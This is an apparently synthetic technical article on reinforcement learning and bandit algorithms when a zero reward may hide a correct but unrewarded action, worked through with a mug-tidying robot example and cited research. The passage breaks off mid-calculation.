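# When a zero reward is ambiguous: telling a wrong answer from a correct one that went unrewarded

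## Binary rewards and the two meanings of a zero

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns what to do from rewards. The reward is often binary, with a 1 for a good result and a 0 otherwise. For example, a household robot that is learning to tidy a room picks a mug up off the floor and puts it in the cupboard, in the dishwasher or on the desk. If its owner presses a button marked "good" within a minute, the robot records a 1. Otherwise, it records a 0. A 0 may mean that the robot chose the wrong place, or that it chose the right place but the owner was on the phone. The robot has to learn from the 0 without knowing which happened.

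*A Comparison of textual bandit Approaches to human-in-the-loop robot task completion* (McNeill and Lyons, 2019) simulated a robot much like this one and treated its task as a contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation (the context), picks one action, and gets a reward for that action only. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing a row of slot machines finds out only what the chosen machine pays. Similarly, a robot that gets a 1 for choosing the cupboard has no information about what the dishwasher would have earned, so it must sometimes try actions whose rewards are uncertain.

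The other defining feature is that actions have no later consequences. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes a task of this type as one where an action changes the chance of immediate feedback but not which situations come next. This is a simplification for a real robot, since a mug left on the desk may be in the way tomorrow. But in a long chain of decisions, a 0 might be due to a move made ten steps earlier, and the bandit setting usefully rules out that explanation.

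A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the learner picks actions in each context. For example, the robot's policy might be to put clean mugs in the cupboard nine times in ten and otherwise try somewhere else. Regret, the usual measure of how well a learner does, is the total reward lost over all rounds by not always taking the best action. Suppose the best place for a mug earns 0.4 presses per round on average and the robot has settled on a place that earns 0.3. It loses an average of 0.1 presses per round, or 100 presses after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after 10,000. This is linear regret, where the loss per round never shrinks.

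Good algorithms keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, which is the criterion for low regret in *Contextual Bandits with Cross-learning* (2018). For the simpler bandit without contexts, standard methods keep regret to about the square root of the product of the number of rounds and the number of actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, ten times as many rounds bring only about three times the regret. But these guarantees concern the reward the learner receives. Because a correct action can also receive a zero, the robot that collects the most presses may not be the one that puts the most things away correctly.

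### How often a zero hides a correct action

Two probabilities describe the problem. The correctness rate, p(x,a), is the probability that action a is correct in context x. The crediting rate, q(x,a), is the probability that a correct action a in context x receives a reward of 1, and 1 − q is the withholding rate. A wrong action never receives a 1, so the probability of a 1 is pq.

Suppose the robot places mugs correctly 80% of the time, and the owner presses the button after half of the correct placements. In 100 rounds, 40 correct placements get a reward of 1 and the other 40 get 0. The 20 wrong placements also get 0. Of the 60 zeros, 40 follow correct placements, so the chance that a given zero came after a correct placement is about 0.67.

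In general a zero can come about in two ways: a correct action without a reward, with probability p(1 − q), or a wrong action, with probability 1 − p. Together these make 1 − pq. Dividing the one by the total gives

P(correct | 0) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

If the robot is right only 30% of the time and the owner's habits stay the same, the result is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18.

The formula is easier to grasp in odds. Before the reward arrives, the odds that the action was correct are p to 1 − p. A zero multiplies those odds by 1 − q, so in the first example they fall from 4:1 to 2:1. A zero therefore lowers the belief that the action was correct, unless the learner was already certain or the owner never presses the button. The belief still stays above one half whenever p is greater than 1/(2 − q). For an owner who credits half of all successes, that means any p above two thirds.

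| Correctness rate p | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Each entry is the probability that a zero followed a correct action. The right-hand column is surprising. With an attentive teacher who rewards nine in ten correct actions, a beginner can safely read a zero as an error. Once the learner is right 95% of the time, about two thirds of its zeros follow correct actions, even though the teacher has not changed.

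To use the formula, a learner needs p and q separately, but it can estimate only their product from the rewards. Suppose 40% of the mugs put in the cupboard have been followed by a 1. That fits p = 0.8 with q = 0.5. It also fits p = 0.4 with q = 1, where every zero is a real error, and p = 1 with q = 0.4, where none is. With more rounds, the learner can estimate the 40% more exactly, but all of these pairs remain just as plausible.

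The same difficulty arises in positive-unlabeled learning, where the only examples with a label are some of the positive ones. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, gives the example of personalised advertising, in which people click on only some of the ads that interest them. The probability that a positive example gets a label, called the propensity score, corresponds to q. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives the same product from the same assumption that negative examples never get a label. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that a naive classifier that treats the label as the truth estimates the probability that an example has a label rather than the probability that it is positive.

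*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls the problem "ill-defined" when the propensity score is unknown, because a missing label can be explained equally well by a low chance of being positive or a low chance of being labeled. Outside knowledge can resolve the ambiguity by supplying the propensity score, as when a hospital has a written protocol for whom it tests. Bandit learning adds a complication because the learner's own choices determine which contexts and actions it gets any evidence about.

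### Ambiguous zeros, visible blanks and an explicit "wrong"

An ambiguous zero is a reward of 0 that could mean either that the action was wrong or that it was correct but went unrewarded. A visible blank is a reward that the learner knows is missing. *Contextual Bandit with Missing Rewards* (Bouneffouf, Upadhyay and Khazaeni, 2020) studies visible blanks. In one of its examples, a patient never returns after a doctor prescribes a treatment, so the doctor knows that the result is missing but not whether the treatment worked. The paper's algorithm fills in each blank with the average reward from similar contexts, which is possible only because it can distinguish a blank from a failure.

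Another of their examples is an online ad that gets no click, where the user may have disliked the ad or the connection may have dropped. Unless the system logs dropped connections, the zero is ambiguous, and their algorithm could not determine which rewards to fill in.

Storing missing rewards as zeros can distort the robot's estimate of how often it is correct. Suppose its owner checks a random half of all placements and honestly reports a 1 or a 0 for each one checked. With p = 0.8, 100 rounds give 40 ones, 10 zeros for wrong placements, and 50 blanks. A robot that drops the blanks finds 40 successes in 50 reports and correctly estimates the correctness rate as 0.8. If the software stores every blank as a 0, the robot finds 40 successes in 100 rounds, and 40 of its 60 zeros are for correct actions. These numbers match the earlier example, but here they result only from how the software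 stores blanks. Some researchers store missing rewards as zeros deliberately. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), a study of learning when only part of a data set has rewards, uses a method that replaces the unknown rewards with zero before learning begins.

Other feedback channels also include an explicit "wrong". In the experiments in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), people training a virtual dog could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The customer-support bot in *Contextual Bandit Applications in Customer Support Bot* (2021) ends with a survey whose result is "yes", "no" or "skipped".

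With a channel like this, silence can even be evidence that the action was correct. Suppose the robot's owner has a second button marked "wrong" and presses it after nine errors in ten, while still pressing "good" after only half of the successes. With p = 0.8, silence now follows 40 correct placements and 2 wrong ones in every 100, so it raises the belief that the placement was correct from 0.8 to 0.95. With the "good" button alone, the same owner's silence lowered it to 0.67. A visible blank is uninformative only if blanks are equally likely after correct and incorrect actions.

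### Where the situation arises

Human teachers are the oldest source of ambiguous zeros. Loftin, Peng and colleagues observe that when a dog trainer gives treats and rarely scolds, a missing treat indicates a mistake. When a trainer only scolds, silence indicates a correct action. A teacher's strategy is their pattern of responding or staying silent after correct and incorrect actions, and the learner usually has to guess it. Silence is most ambiguous when a teacher praises correct actions only now and then, because it can follow either a mistake or a correct action that went unpraised.

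Software with a "like" button produces many ambiguous zeros. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) gave each chatbot response a 1 if the user had added a heart to it and a 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, so nearly all of the data consists of zeros, and each zero provides almost no information about whether the response was good. For example, if four responses in five deserved a heart and only those ever got one, a single zero would lower the probability that a response was good from 0.8 to 0.7998.

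Automatic checkers are the third source, and they involve no human inattention. Developers train language models on mathematics and code by having a program score each answer 1 or 0. A checker that compares text with an answer key may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", which is a false negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. That percentage directly measures the quantity in the table above. Checkers also accept some wrong answers, an error that the p and q model leaves out. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives each error its own rate, and its false-negative rate is the same as the withholding rate.

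Training a language model can be treated as a bandit problem in which the prompt is the context, the whole answer is the action, and the score is the reward. Each token (a word or piece of a word) could instead be treated as a separate action. But Rad and colleagues argue that it is often more appropriate to treat the whole answer as a single decision, because the score arrives only when the answer is complete and applies to all of it.

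The remaining condition is that one action must not affect the next context. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that many methods for training on human judgements meet this condition by treating prompts as independent of each other. That assumption fits long conversations less well, because the user's next message depends on the last answer.

The robot had only three places to put a mug, but a prompt has an enormous number of possible answers. Rad and colleagues handle this by grouping answers into a few recurring lines of reasoning and treating each group as one action. Training does have an advantage over the household, because the developer can draw many answers to the same prompt and have them all scored, while the owner sees the robot put one mug in one place.

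### Four ways to treat a zero

A learner can average the zero in with the ones as a low reward, assuming that better actions will still receive more ones. It can ignore the zero and learn only from rounds with explicit feedback. It can interpret the zero using a model of the teacher, in which silence is stronger evidence of a wrong answer the more often the teacher praises success. Or it can get a clearer signal. The robot in *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024), which feeds people who need help with eating, has six ways of picking up a piece of food and a seventh action, asking the person which of the six is best. Each question adds to that person's workload, and the learner receives a penalty for it.

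Much of the disagreement is about whether the crediting rate, q, varies between actions. If q is the same for every action in a given context, the action with the highest p also has the highest pq, and a learner that counts zeros as low rewards will find it, though slowly. If q varies, a mediocre action that people like to praise can earn more reward on average than a better one they take for granted, and the learner will keep choosing it however long it trains. How much q varies in practice is an empirical question, and the answer may differ among robot owners, chatbot users and answer checkers.

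A learner that ignores zeros avoids penalizing correct answers that went unrewarded, but if the teacher has only a "good" button, it can learn only from successes. Decoding the zeros requires an estimate of the teacher's strategy, which can't be made from the ones alone, and a wrong estimate may do more harm than none. Decoding also assumes that people mean something by their silence. Asking the teacher what a zero meant avoids the guesswork if the answers are reliable, but it is then limited by how many questions the learner can ask.

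## Counting a zero as a low reward

The simplest practice is to record every unrewarded round as a 0 and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on the results. This requires no model of the teacher, no estimate of the crediting rate and no extra questions. The learner treats some correct actions as failures, but if the owner credits correct actions at the same rate wherever the robot puts the mug, every place loses the same fraction of its average reward, so the best place still has the highest average.

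Suppose the cupboard is correct 80% of the time and the desk 60%, and the owner presses the button after half of the correct placements of either kind. The average rewards are then 0.4 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.6. Choosing the desk loses, on average, 0.1 presses and 0.2 correct placements per round, so regret in correct placements is regret in presses divided by q. If the loss per round shrinks toward zero in presses, it also shrinks toward zero in correct placements.

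Existing guarantees therefore still apply, provided the smaller rewards meet the algorithm's assumptions. For example, *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves sub-linear regret for contextual bandits with binary feedback when a neural network estimates the rewards. The crediting rate may also differ between contexts. If the owner is attentive in the morning and distracted in the evening, every place earns less in the evening, but the robot can still find the best place for each time of day.

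Even knowing q may not help the robot. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) studies a learner that sees a distorted reward and knows how the distortion changes each action's average. Two of the paper's algorithms compute a score for each action from the observed rewards, then undo the distortion. For the robot, this means dividing by q. Dividing every score by 0.5 leaves their order unchanged, so the robot makes the same choices as it would without the correction.

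Resler and Mansour (2018), in *Adversarial Online Learning with noise*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that each action has a fixed success rate. In their model, noise flips each outcome with a constant probability. An algorithm that treats the noisy outcomes as the true ones has regret of at most (2/ε)√(TK ln K), where T is the number of rounds, K is the number of actions and ε is 1 minus twice the flip probability. Knowing the noise rate could improve this bound by no more than a logarithmic factor. Their noise also turns failures into successes, which withholding does not, but the proof requires only that noise shrink all differences between actions by the same factor, so it also works for withheld rewards with q in place of ε.

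The argument also covers policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly and are the usual way to train language models with rewards. After each round, the basic method changes the policy's parameters by r∇log π(a|x), where r is the reward and ∇log π(a|x) is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. With clean rewards, the expected update in context x is

Σₐ π(a|x) p(x,a) ∇log π(a|x).

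Withholding replaces p with qp. Since q is the same for every action, it factors out of the sum, so the expected update keeps its direction and becomes q times as long. Rad and colleagues find a similar result for a method that also rescales the rewards. The average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones is proportional to 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which equals q when wrong answers never earn a 1.

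*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) offers some practical support for this. When the false-negative rate of a noisy checker rose from 5% to 50%, with its false-positive rate fixed at 5%, the best average score on unit tests (small programs that check code) stayed between 0.89 and 0.90. Each setting had only one random seed, so small differences mean little, but a large effect of withholding rewards for correct answers would have been visible.

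### The price of not knowing which rewards are missing

The robot still needs more rounds to find the best place. Suppose it tries each place n times and compares the average rewards. A binary reward with mean m has variance m(1 − m), and the variance of the difference between the two averages is the sum of the two reward variances divided by n. The number of tries needed therefore grows with the sum of the reward variances divided by the squared gap between the means.

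With clean rewards, the variances are 0.16 and 0.24 and the gap is 0.2. The sum of the variances divided by the square of the gap is 0.40/0.04 = 10, so after 10 tries of each place, the typical error in the difference is as large as the gap. The robot needs 40 tries of each for the gap to be twice the typical error. With q = 0.5, the variances are 0.24 and 0.21 and the gap is 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.45/0.01 = 45, so the robot needs 180 tries of each place for the gap to be twice the typical error.

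If the owner instead reported honestly on a random half of the placements and left the rest visibly blank, the robot would need twice as many tries as with clean rewards, or 20 units. So missing rewards account for 10 of the 35 extra units, and not knowing which ones are missing accounts for the other 25.

| Crediting or reporting rate q | Visible blanks | Ambiguous zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
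| 0.9 | 11 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 325 |

For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the formula behind the right-hand column is

[(p₁ + p₂)/q − (p₁² + p₂²)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Counting a zero as a low reward adds few units when the robot is weeding out bad actions, but many when it is choosing between good ones. Suppose two places are correct 4% and 2% of the time, with q = 0.5. The robot needs 290 units with visible blanks and 295 with ambiguous zeros. If the places are correct 98% and 96% of the time, the gap is the same and the robot still needs 290 units with visible blanks, but it needs about 5,000 with ambiguous zeros. Two nearly perfect actions differ only in their rare errors, so in 100 rounds the robot has to detect the difference between 2 errors and 4 among almost 50 withheld rewards.

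A better algorithm can't avoid these extra wrong choices if it receives only the ambiguous zeros. Gajane and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often any algorithm that performs well across all problems must choose the worse action. The bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish two probability distributions. In the long run, the robot must choose the desk at least 9.6 ln T times with clean rewards and 46 ln T times with q = 0.5, which is close to the ratio of 10 to 45. They also derive a simpler upper bound on regret that grows with 1/q². This bound overstates the increase when q is small, because the variance shrinks along with the gap between the averages. At q = 0.1 it gives a hundredfold increase, while the table shows an increase of about 33 times.

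When a learner can see that feedback is missing, the missing feedback also doesn't lower an action's average reward. In the models in *Effective Dimension in Bandit Problems under Censorship* (2023) and *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (2024), each action has its own probability of returning feedback, and the learner sees whether any arrived. An action with a low probability therefore produces fewer reports, not lower ones.

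### What a zero does inside the algorithm

In an algorithm that keeps an average for each action, a zero always lowers the average. If the cupboard has given 4 rewards in 10 rounds, another zero takes its average from 0.40 to 0.36.

Loftin and colleagues tested an algorithm of this kind, modelled on the chat agent COBOT, with people who could reward, punish or do nothing. Counting silence as 0 led to a fully correct policy in 19% of sessions, and ignoring it led to one in 17%. A third algorithm reached 53% by treating feedback as evidence about which action was correct instead of as a number to average. It also ignored silence, so its success came from how it used the explicit feedback. That is a reason to doubt averaging, but it does not show that counting silence as zero was the problem.

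In the basic policy-gradient method, a zero has no direct effect because the update is multiplied by the reward. But most implementations subtract a baseline from the reward, often the average reward, so the update becomes (r − b)∇log π(a|x). *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the resulting weights for binary rewards with average m: 1 − m for a reward of 1, and −m for a reward of 0. A zero therefore acts as a penalty that grows as the average reward rises.

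Suppose the robot chooses the cupboard and the desk equally often, so its average reward is 0.35. Subtracting this baseline gives a 1 a weight of 0.65 and a 0 a weight of −0.35. In 100 cupboard rounds, 40 rewards push the robot toward the cupboard and 60 zeros push it away, although 40 of those zeros follow correct placements. The average weight for the cupboard is still positive, at 0.40 × 0.65 − 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.05. For the desk it is −0.05. Without the baseline, the average weights would be 0.40 and 0.30. The cupboard's average is 0.1 higher than the desk's either way, and only this difference matters because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

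This holds for any baseline that does not depend on the chosen action, because the average of ∇log π(a|x) over the policy's own choices is zero. The expected update is therefore the same whether a zero counts as nothing or as a penalty, but in this example the baseline reduces the variance of the update by about a third.

Baselines of 0 and 0.7 are equally far from 0.35 and give updates with the same variance, but they can lead to different behavior. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call learning with a low baseline "committal", because almost any action the learner tries becomes more likely to be tried again. They demonstrated this with natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps after rarely chosen actions. One action always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0, so with a baseline of −1, even a zero counted as a gain. Depending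 on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of runs got stuck on the worse action. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this.

Earlier work by other researchers showed that natural policy gradient without a baseline can settle permanently on a worse action, even when the learner observes each chosen action's true average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the policy's current average reward, with a suitable step size, leads to the best action with probability 1. The variance is unbounded with or without the baseline, so the paper attributes the improvement to less aggressive updates. Penalizing zeros also penalizes correct actions that went unrewarded, but it can stop the robot from committing too early to whichever place earned the first few presses.

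Without a baseline, answers with a reward of 0 contribute nothing to the update, so the model is trained only to imitate the answers that earned a 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a form of supervised fine-tuning and gives STaR and ReST as examples. In rejection sampling, a similar method, developers generate many answers, score them with a reward model and fine-tune on the best. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it was part of the training of WebGPT and Llama 2 Chat. When the answers are freshly sampled from the current model, discarding the zeros gives the same expected update as penalizing them relative to a baseline, because an action that rarely earns a 1 is rarely reinforced.

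Experiments with language models fit the warning about early commitment. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), training only on correct answers quickly reduced the variety of the model's output, and its reasoning got worse as training continued. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on either correct or incorrect answers alone could work when the model was already strong at the task, but correct answers were more useful when the model was weak.

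The equivalence fails when the learner trains on old data. Suppose an earlier policy put 90% of the mugs on the desk, and the robot learns to imitate only the rewarded placements in its log. Desk placements yield 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 rewards per logged round and cupboard placements yield 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the robot learns to choose the desk 87% of the time. If it first subtracts the log's average reward of 0.31, desk placements get a negative average weight and cupboard placements a positive one, so training pushes the robot toward the cupboard.

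Le Roux and colleagues show that, on logged data, a positive baseline pushes the new policy away from the old one and a negative baseline pulls it closer. They also warn that penalizing logged actions can make training unstable, because the method can keep lowering an action's probability without limit. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, find that shifting the baseline by a constant can make a learner more cautious about actions that the data cover poorly. With old data, the choice between ignoring a zero and penalizing it therefore affects what the robot learns as well as how noisy the learning is.

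### What a correct ranking leaves out

Even with a constant crediting rate, the robot doesn't learn how accurate it is, because the cupboard's average reward of 0.4 fits any accuracy from 40% to 100%. The robot can learn the ratio of the two accuracies, since 0.4/0.3 equals 0.8/0.6. It can also infer that the desk is correct at most 75% of the time, because the cupboard can't be correct more than 100%. But the owner can't use these rewards to decide whether the robot is reliable enough to handle the good china.

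Artificially balanced data can distort the scale further. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict heart reactions on a million conversations, 10% of which had a heart, a much higher rate than in ordinary use. Such a model can rank responses by how likely they are to get a heart, but its raw output is not the share of users who would give one, let alone the share of responses that are good.

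A second limitation appears when the robot compares an action with one whose value it already knows. Suppose it can ask the owner where the mug goes, which always leads to a correct placement but carries a fixed penalty of 0.3 for the interruption. Asking is worth 0.7. The cupboard is worth 0.8, so the robot should put the mug there without asking. But the cupboard's recorded average is only 0.4, so the robot will keep asking. To correct this, the robot would need to know q.

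The same problem affects language models trained with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Cao and colleagues describe the standard form of this penalty, in which a number β sets the strength. The best policy under it multiplies each action's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). If the cupboard and the desk start out equally likely and β is 0.1, clean rewards would lead the robot to choose the cupboard 88% of the time. With q = 0.5, that falls to 73%, because the penalty is now twice as strong relative to the rewards. The developer could halve β to compensate, but would again need to know q.

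Comparisons between users are unreliable too. If one owner rewards 90% of correct placements and another rewards 30%, a robot that is right half the time in the first home averages 0.45 rewards per round, while one that is right 90% of the time in the second home averages only 0.27. A manufacturer that ranked its robots by button presses would rank the less accurate one higher.

Pooling the data can also mislead a single learner. Suppose the robot tries the desk mostly in the first home and the cupboard mostly in the second. The desk will earn about 0.54 and the cupboard about 0.24, even though the cupboard is better in both homes and each owner treats the two places alike. The same thing can happen in one home if the owner starts rewarding less often after the robot finishes testing the desk. Loftin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people can give less feedback as training goes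 on. The robot should therefore compare actions under the same owner and over the same period, or include both in the context.

The case for counting zeros as low rewards depends on the crediting rate being the same for every action in a given context. Resler and Mansour prove that if noise varies in ways the learner cannot see, a good action and a bad one can look identical, and no algorithm can then guarantee sublinear regret. Some variation is harmless. The cupboard still has the higher average reward as long as its crediting rate is more than three quarters of the desk's.

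## Ignoring rounds without feedback

Counting zeros as low rewards can make a robot unlearn a good habit. Suppose a robot has learned to put mugs in the cupboard, and its satisfied owner stops pressing the feedback buttons. Each new zero lowers the cupboard's average reward until it falls below the desk's, and the robot starts leaving mugs on the desk. A robot that ignored rounds without feedback would keep using the cupboard.

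Whether silence deserves to be ignored depends on how often it follows correct and wrong actions. It multiplies the odds that an action was correct by

P(silence | correct) / P(silence | wrong).

When the ratio is 1, as with an owner who honestly judges a random half of all placements, silence should not change the robot's estimates. The ratio is below 1 for an owner who only praises and above 1 for an owner who only scolds. Without information about which kind of owner it has, the robot has no basis for raising or lowering an estimate after silence, so leaving the estimate unchanged is a cautious choice. But this still assumes that the owner's ratio is 1.

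### Updating only on explicit feedback

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built this rule into TAMER, a framework in which a person trains a program with positive and negative feedback. The program has a model that predicts the feedback for each action in each situation, and it picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It adjusts the model to reduce the prediction error when feedback arrives, and leaves the model unchanged when none does. Knox and Stone chose this rule because a silent trainer may not be paying attention, or may have quit once the program did what they wanted.

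Suppose the robot predicts feedback of 1.0 for the cupboard and 0.5 for the desk, and each update moves a prediction a tenth of the way toward the feedback. If the owner leaves and the robot counts silence as 0, the cupboard's prediction falls to 0.48 after seven rounds and the robot switches to the desk. With TAMER, the cupboard's prediction stays at 1.0.

Knox and Stone designed TAMER for tasks with many steps, but its treatment of feedback suits bandit problems. They assume that an attentive trainer considers an action's later effects when judging it, so the learner can treat feedback as a label on the action it just took. In their two test tasks, TAMER learners reached a good policy faster than programs that learned without a trainer. That comparison shows the value of human feedback, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring the trainer's silence.

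Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, also treat feedback as a label on the action. Their algorithm, Advise, gives each action a probability of being right:

C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

Here d is the number of positive critiques minus the number of negative ones, and C is the teacher's reliability, the probability that a critique is right. With C = 0.7, two positive critiques and no negative ones give a probability of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. A round without feedback doesn't change d, so it doesn't change this probability either.

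The formula follows from Bayes' rule, starting from even odds that the action is right. A positive critique has probability 0.7 after a right action and 0.3 after a wrong one, so it multiplies the odds by 7/3. A negative critique divides them by 7/3. Two positive critiques therefore give odds of 49 to 9. Ten positive and eight negative critiques give the same odds, because eight of each cancel out.

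This calculation assumes that an action is either always right or always wrong in a given context. It works for a mug with one proper place, but not for choosing between a cupboard that is correct 80% of the time and a desk that is correct 60% of the time. If the owner honestly judged 100 placements in each, d would be about 60 for the cupboard and 20 for the desk, and the formula would give both a probability of almost 1.

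Griffith and colleagues report that Advise is robust to infrequent and inconsistent feedback. This is probably because, in the formula, fewer critiques make d grow more slowly without pushing it in either direction, and a lower C gives each critique less weight.

### When praise is the only signal

TAMER relies on punishment to make the learner try something new. Knox and Stone found that always choosing the action with the highest prediction explored enough in their tasks, because a good trainer punishes an unwanted action until another one has a higher prediction. This no longer works if the owner has only a "good" button. Once the owner has pressed it for a mug left on the desk, the prediction for the desk is above zero, while the prediction for the untried cupboard is still zero. Silence never lowers the prediction for the desk, so the robot keeps leaving mugs there and never tries the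 cupboard.

More exploration does not solve the problem for a learner that averages rewards. In 100 rounds each, the robot gets 40 presses for the cupboard and 30 for the desk. If it discards the zeros, the cupboard has 40 successes in 40 rounds and the desk has 30 in 30, so both average 1. A place with one press in 100 rounds would also average 1.

With some algorithms, discarding the zeros is worse than guessing. An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the learner observes more rewards for that action, so the algorithm tries actions it knows little about. But if discarding the zeros leaves every average at 1, only the bonuses differ, and the robot always picks the place with the fewest presses so far.

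Suppose the dishwasher is correct for 10% of mugs, so with q = 0.5, choosing it earns an average of 0.05 presses per round. To keep the number of presses equal across all three places, the robot has to choose the dishwasher most often. In the long run, it puts 77% of the mugs in the dishwasher, 13% on the desk and 10% in the cupboard. Only 23% of its placements are correct, compared with 50% if it chose places at random.

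The basic policy-gradient method avoids this trap when it learns from its own fresh choices, because it adds up rewards instead of averaging them.

Discarding zeros is also harmless if each place is always right or always wrong in a given context and the owner never praises a mistake. One press then proves that a place is right, and the robot only has to keep trying places until it gets a press. But an accidental press could mislead it permanently, and so could a detail missing from the context, such as whether the mug is clean.

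Otherwise, a learner that averages only the rounds with feedback needs some of that feedback to be negative. This could come from a "wrong" button, or from a system that records real failures as 0 and missing reports as blanks. Suppose again that the owner presses "good" after half of the successes and "wrong" after nine errors in ten. In 100 rounds each, the cupboard gets 40 "good" and 18 "wrong" reports, and the desk gets 30 and 36. The averages are 0.69 and 0.45 instead of the true success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, but the cupboard's is still higher. Ignoring rounds without feedback preserves the order of the actions as long as the owner's rates of reporting successes and errors are the same for every action.

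### When the learner can see the blanks

Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, studied what happens when these rates vary. They began with outcomes that go missing completely at random, as in a power outage. If the learner sees each outcome with probability γ, a UCB algorithm that skips the blanks has expected regret of order

√(nT log T / γ),

where n is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds. No algorithm can guarantee better than order √(nT/γ), so skipping the blanks is close to the best possible approach. If only a quarter of the outcomes arrive, regret roughly doubles. The UCB algorithm that performed worse than guessing with ambiguous zeros is therefore nearly optimal when the blanks are visible and random.

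Ignoring rounds without feedback can fail completely if the chance of feedback depends on whether the answer was correct. Suppose the owner tends to comment on surprises. The cupboard is correct 90% of the time, so the owner comments on 10% of its successes and 90% of its failures. The desk is correct 10% of the time, so the owner comments on 90% of its successes and 10% of its failures.

| Placements per 100 rounds | "Good" | "Wrong" | Silence | Actually correct |
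|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 9 | 9 | 82 | 90 |
| Desk | 9 | 9 | 82 | 10 |

The feedback for the two places looks identical, so the robot can only guess, and its regret is linear. Mahrooghi and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that any algorithm without access to a relevant side variable can suffer linear regret. A side variable is something else the learner observes after acting, such as how long a reader stays on a page.

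For the robot, it could be a camera image showing whether the owner found the mug at once. Suppose a placement is correct exactly when the owner does. The robot can then average the reports separately for each value m of the side variable and weight the averages by how often each value occurs:

average reward of a = Σₘ P(m | a) × (average reported reward for a and m).

This gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 for the cupboard and 0.1 for the desk. The method works if, given the action and the side variable, the chance of a report does not depend on whether the placement was correct.

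Mahrooghi and colleagues also ran simulations with ten actions, in which the regret of ordinary UCB grew almost linearly. Biased averages may not explain this, because the best action should have had the highest average no matter which rewards were missing. As they describe the set-up, the best action's mean reward was at least 0.6 for every value of the side variable, while the other actions' means were at most 0.4.

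*Sequential Decision Problems with Missing Feedback* (Palomba, 2025) shows more convincingly how ignoring rounds without feedback can mislead a learner. It simulates two actions with true average rewards of 0.5 and 1, where the same side variable raised both the reward and the chance of observing it. The learner saw 25% of the rewards for the worse action and 90% for the better one. Because the missing rewards were mostly low, the observed rewards averaged 1.16 for the worse action and 1.08 for the better one. After 5,000 rounds, ordinary UCB chose the better action only about a quarter of the time.

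Palomba's alternative, DR-UCB, estimates what each round was worth, including the silent ones. If z is the side information, f(z) the predicted reward and g(z) the estimated chance of a report, the estimate for a round with reward r is

f(z) + o(r − f(z))/g(z),

where o is 1 if a report arrived and 0 if not. A silent round counts as its predicted reward. A reported round also corrects the prediction, and the correction is larger when reports are rare. For example, if a certain kind of round gets a report one time in four, each report has to represent four rounds.

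The estimate is "doubly robust", which means only one of f and g has to be right. Palomba proves that DR-UCB's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the estimates of f and g improve fast enough. In the simulation, DR-UCB's probability of choosing the better action quickly approached 1. The proof covers bandits without contexts, and Palomba leaves contextual bandits for future work.

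### When silence depends on the outcome itself

Sometimes no side variable fully explains why feedback is missing. For example, the owner may comment more often on errors. Mahrooghi and colleagues show that a learner can still recover the true averages if it has a side variable that is related to correctness but, once correctness is fixed, has no further effect on whether the owner gives feedback.

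Suppose the robot puts 1,000 mugs in the cupboard and 800 placements are correct. The owner reports 50% of the correct placements and 90% of the wrong ones. The owner also finds the mug at once after 90% of the correct placements and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | "Good" | "Wrong" | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at once | 360 | 36 | 364 |
| Not found at once | 40 | 144 | 56 |

Let u be the number of silent successes for every "good" report, and v the number of silent errors for every "wrong" report. Reporting depends only on correctness, so u and v are the same in both rows:

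360u + 36v = 364
40u + 144v = 56.

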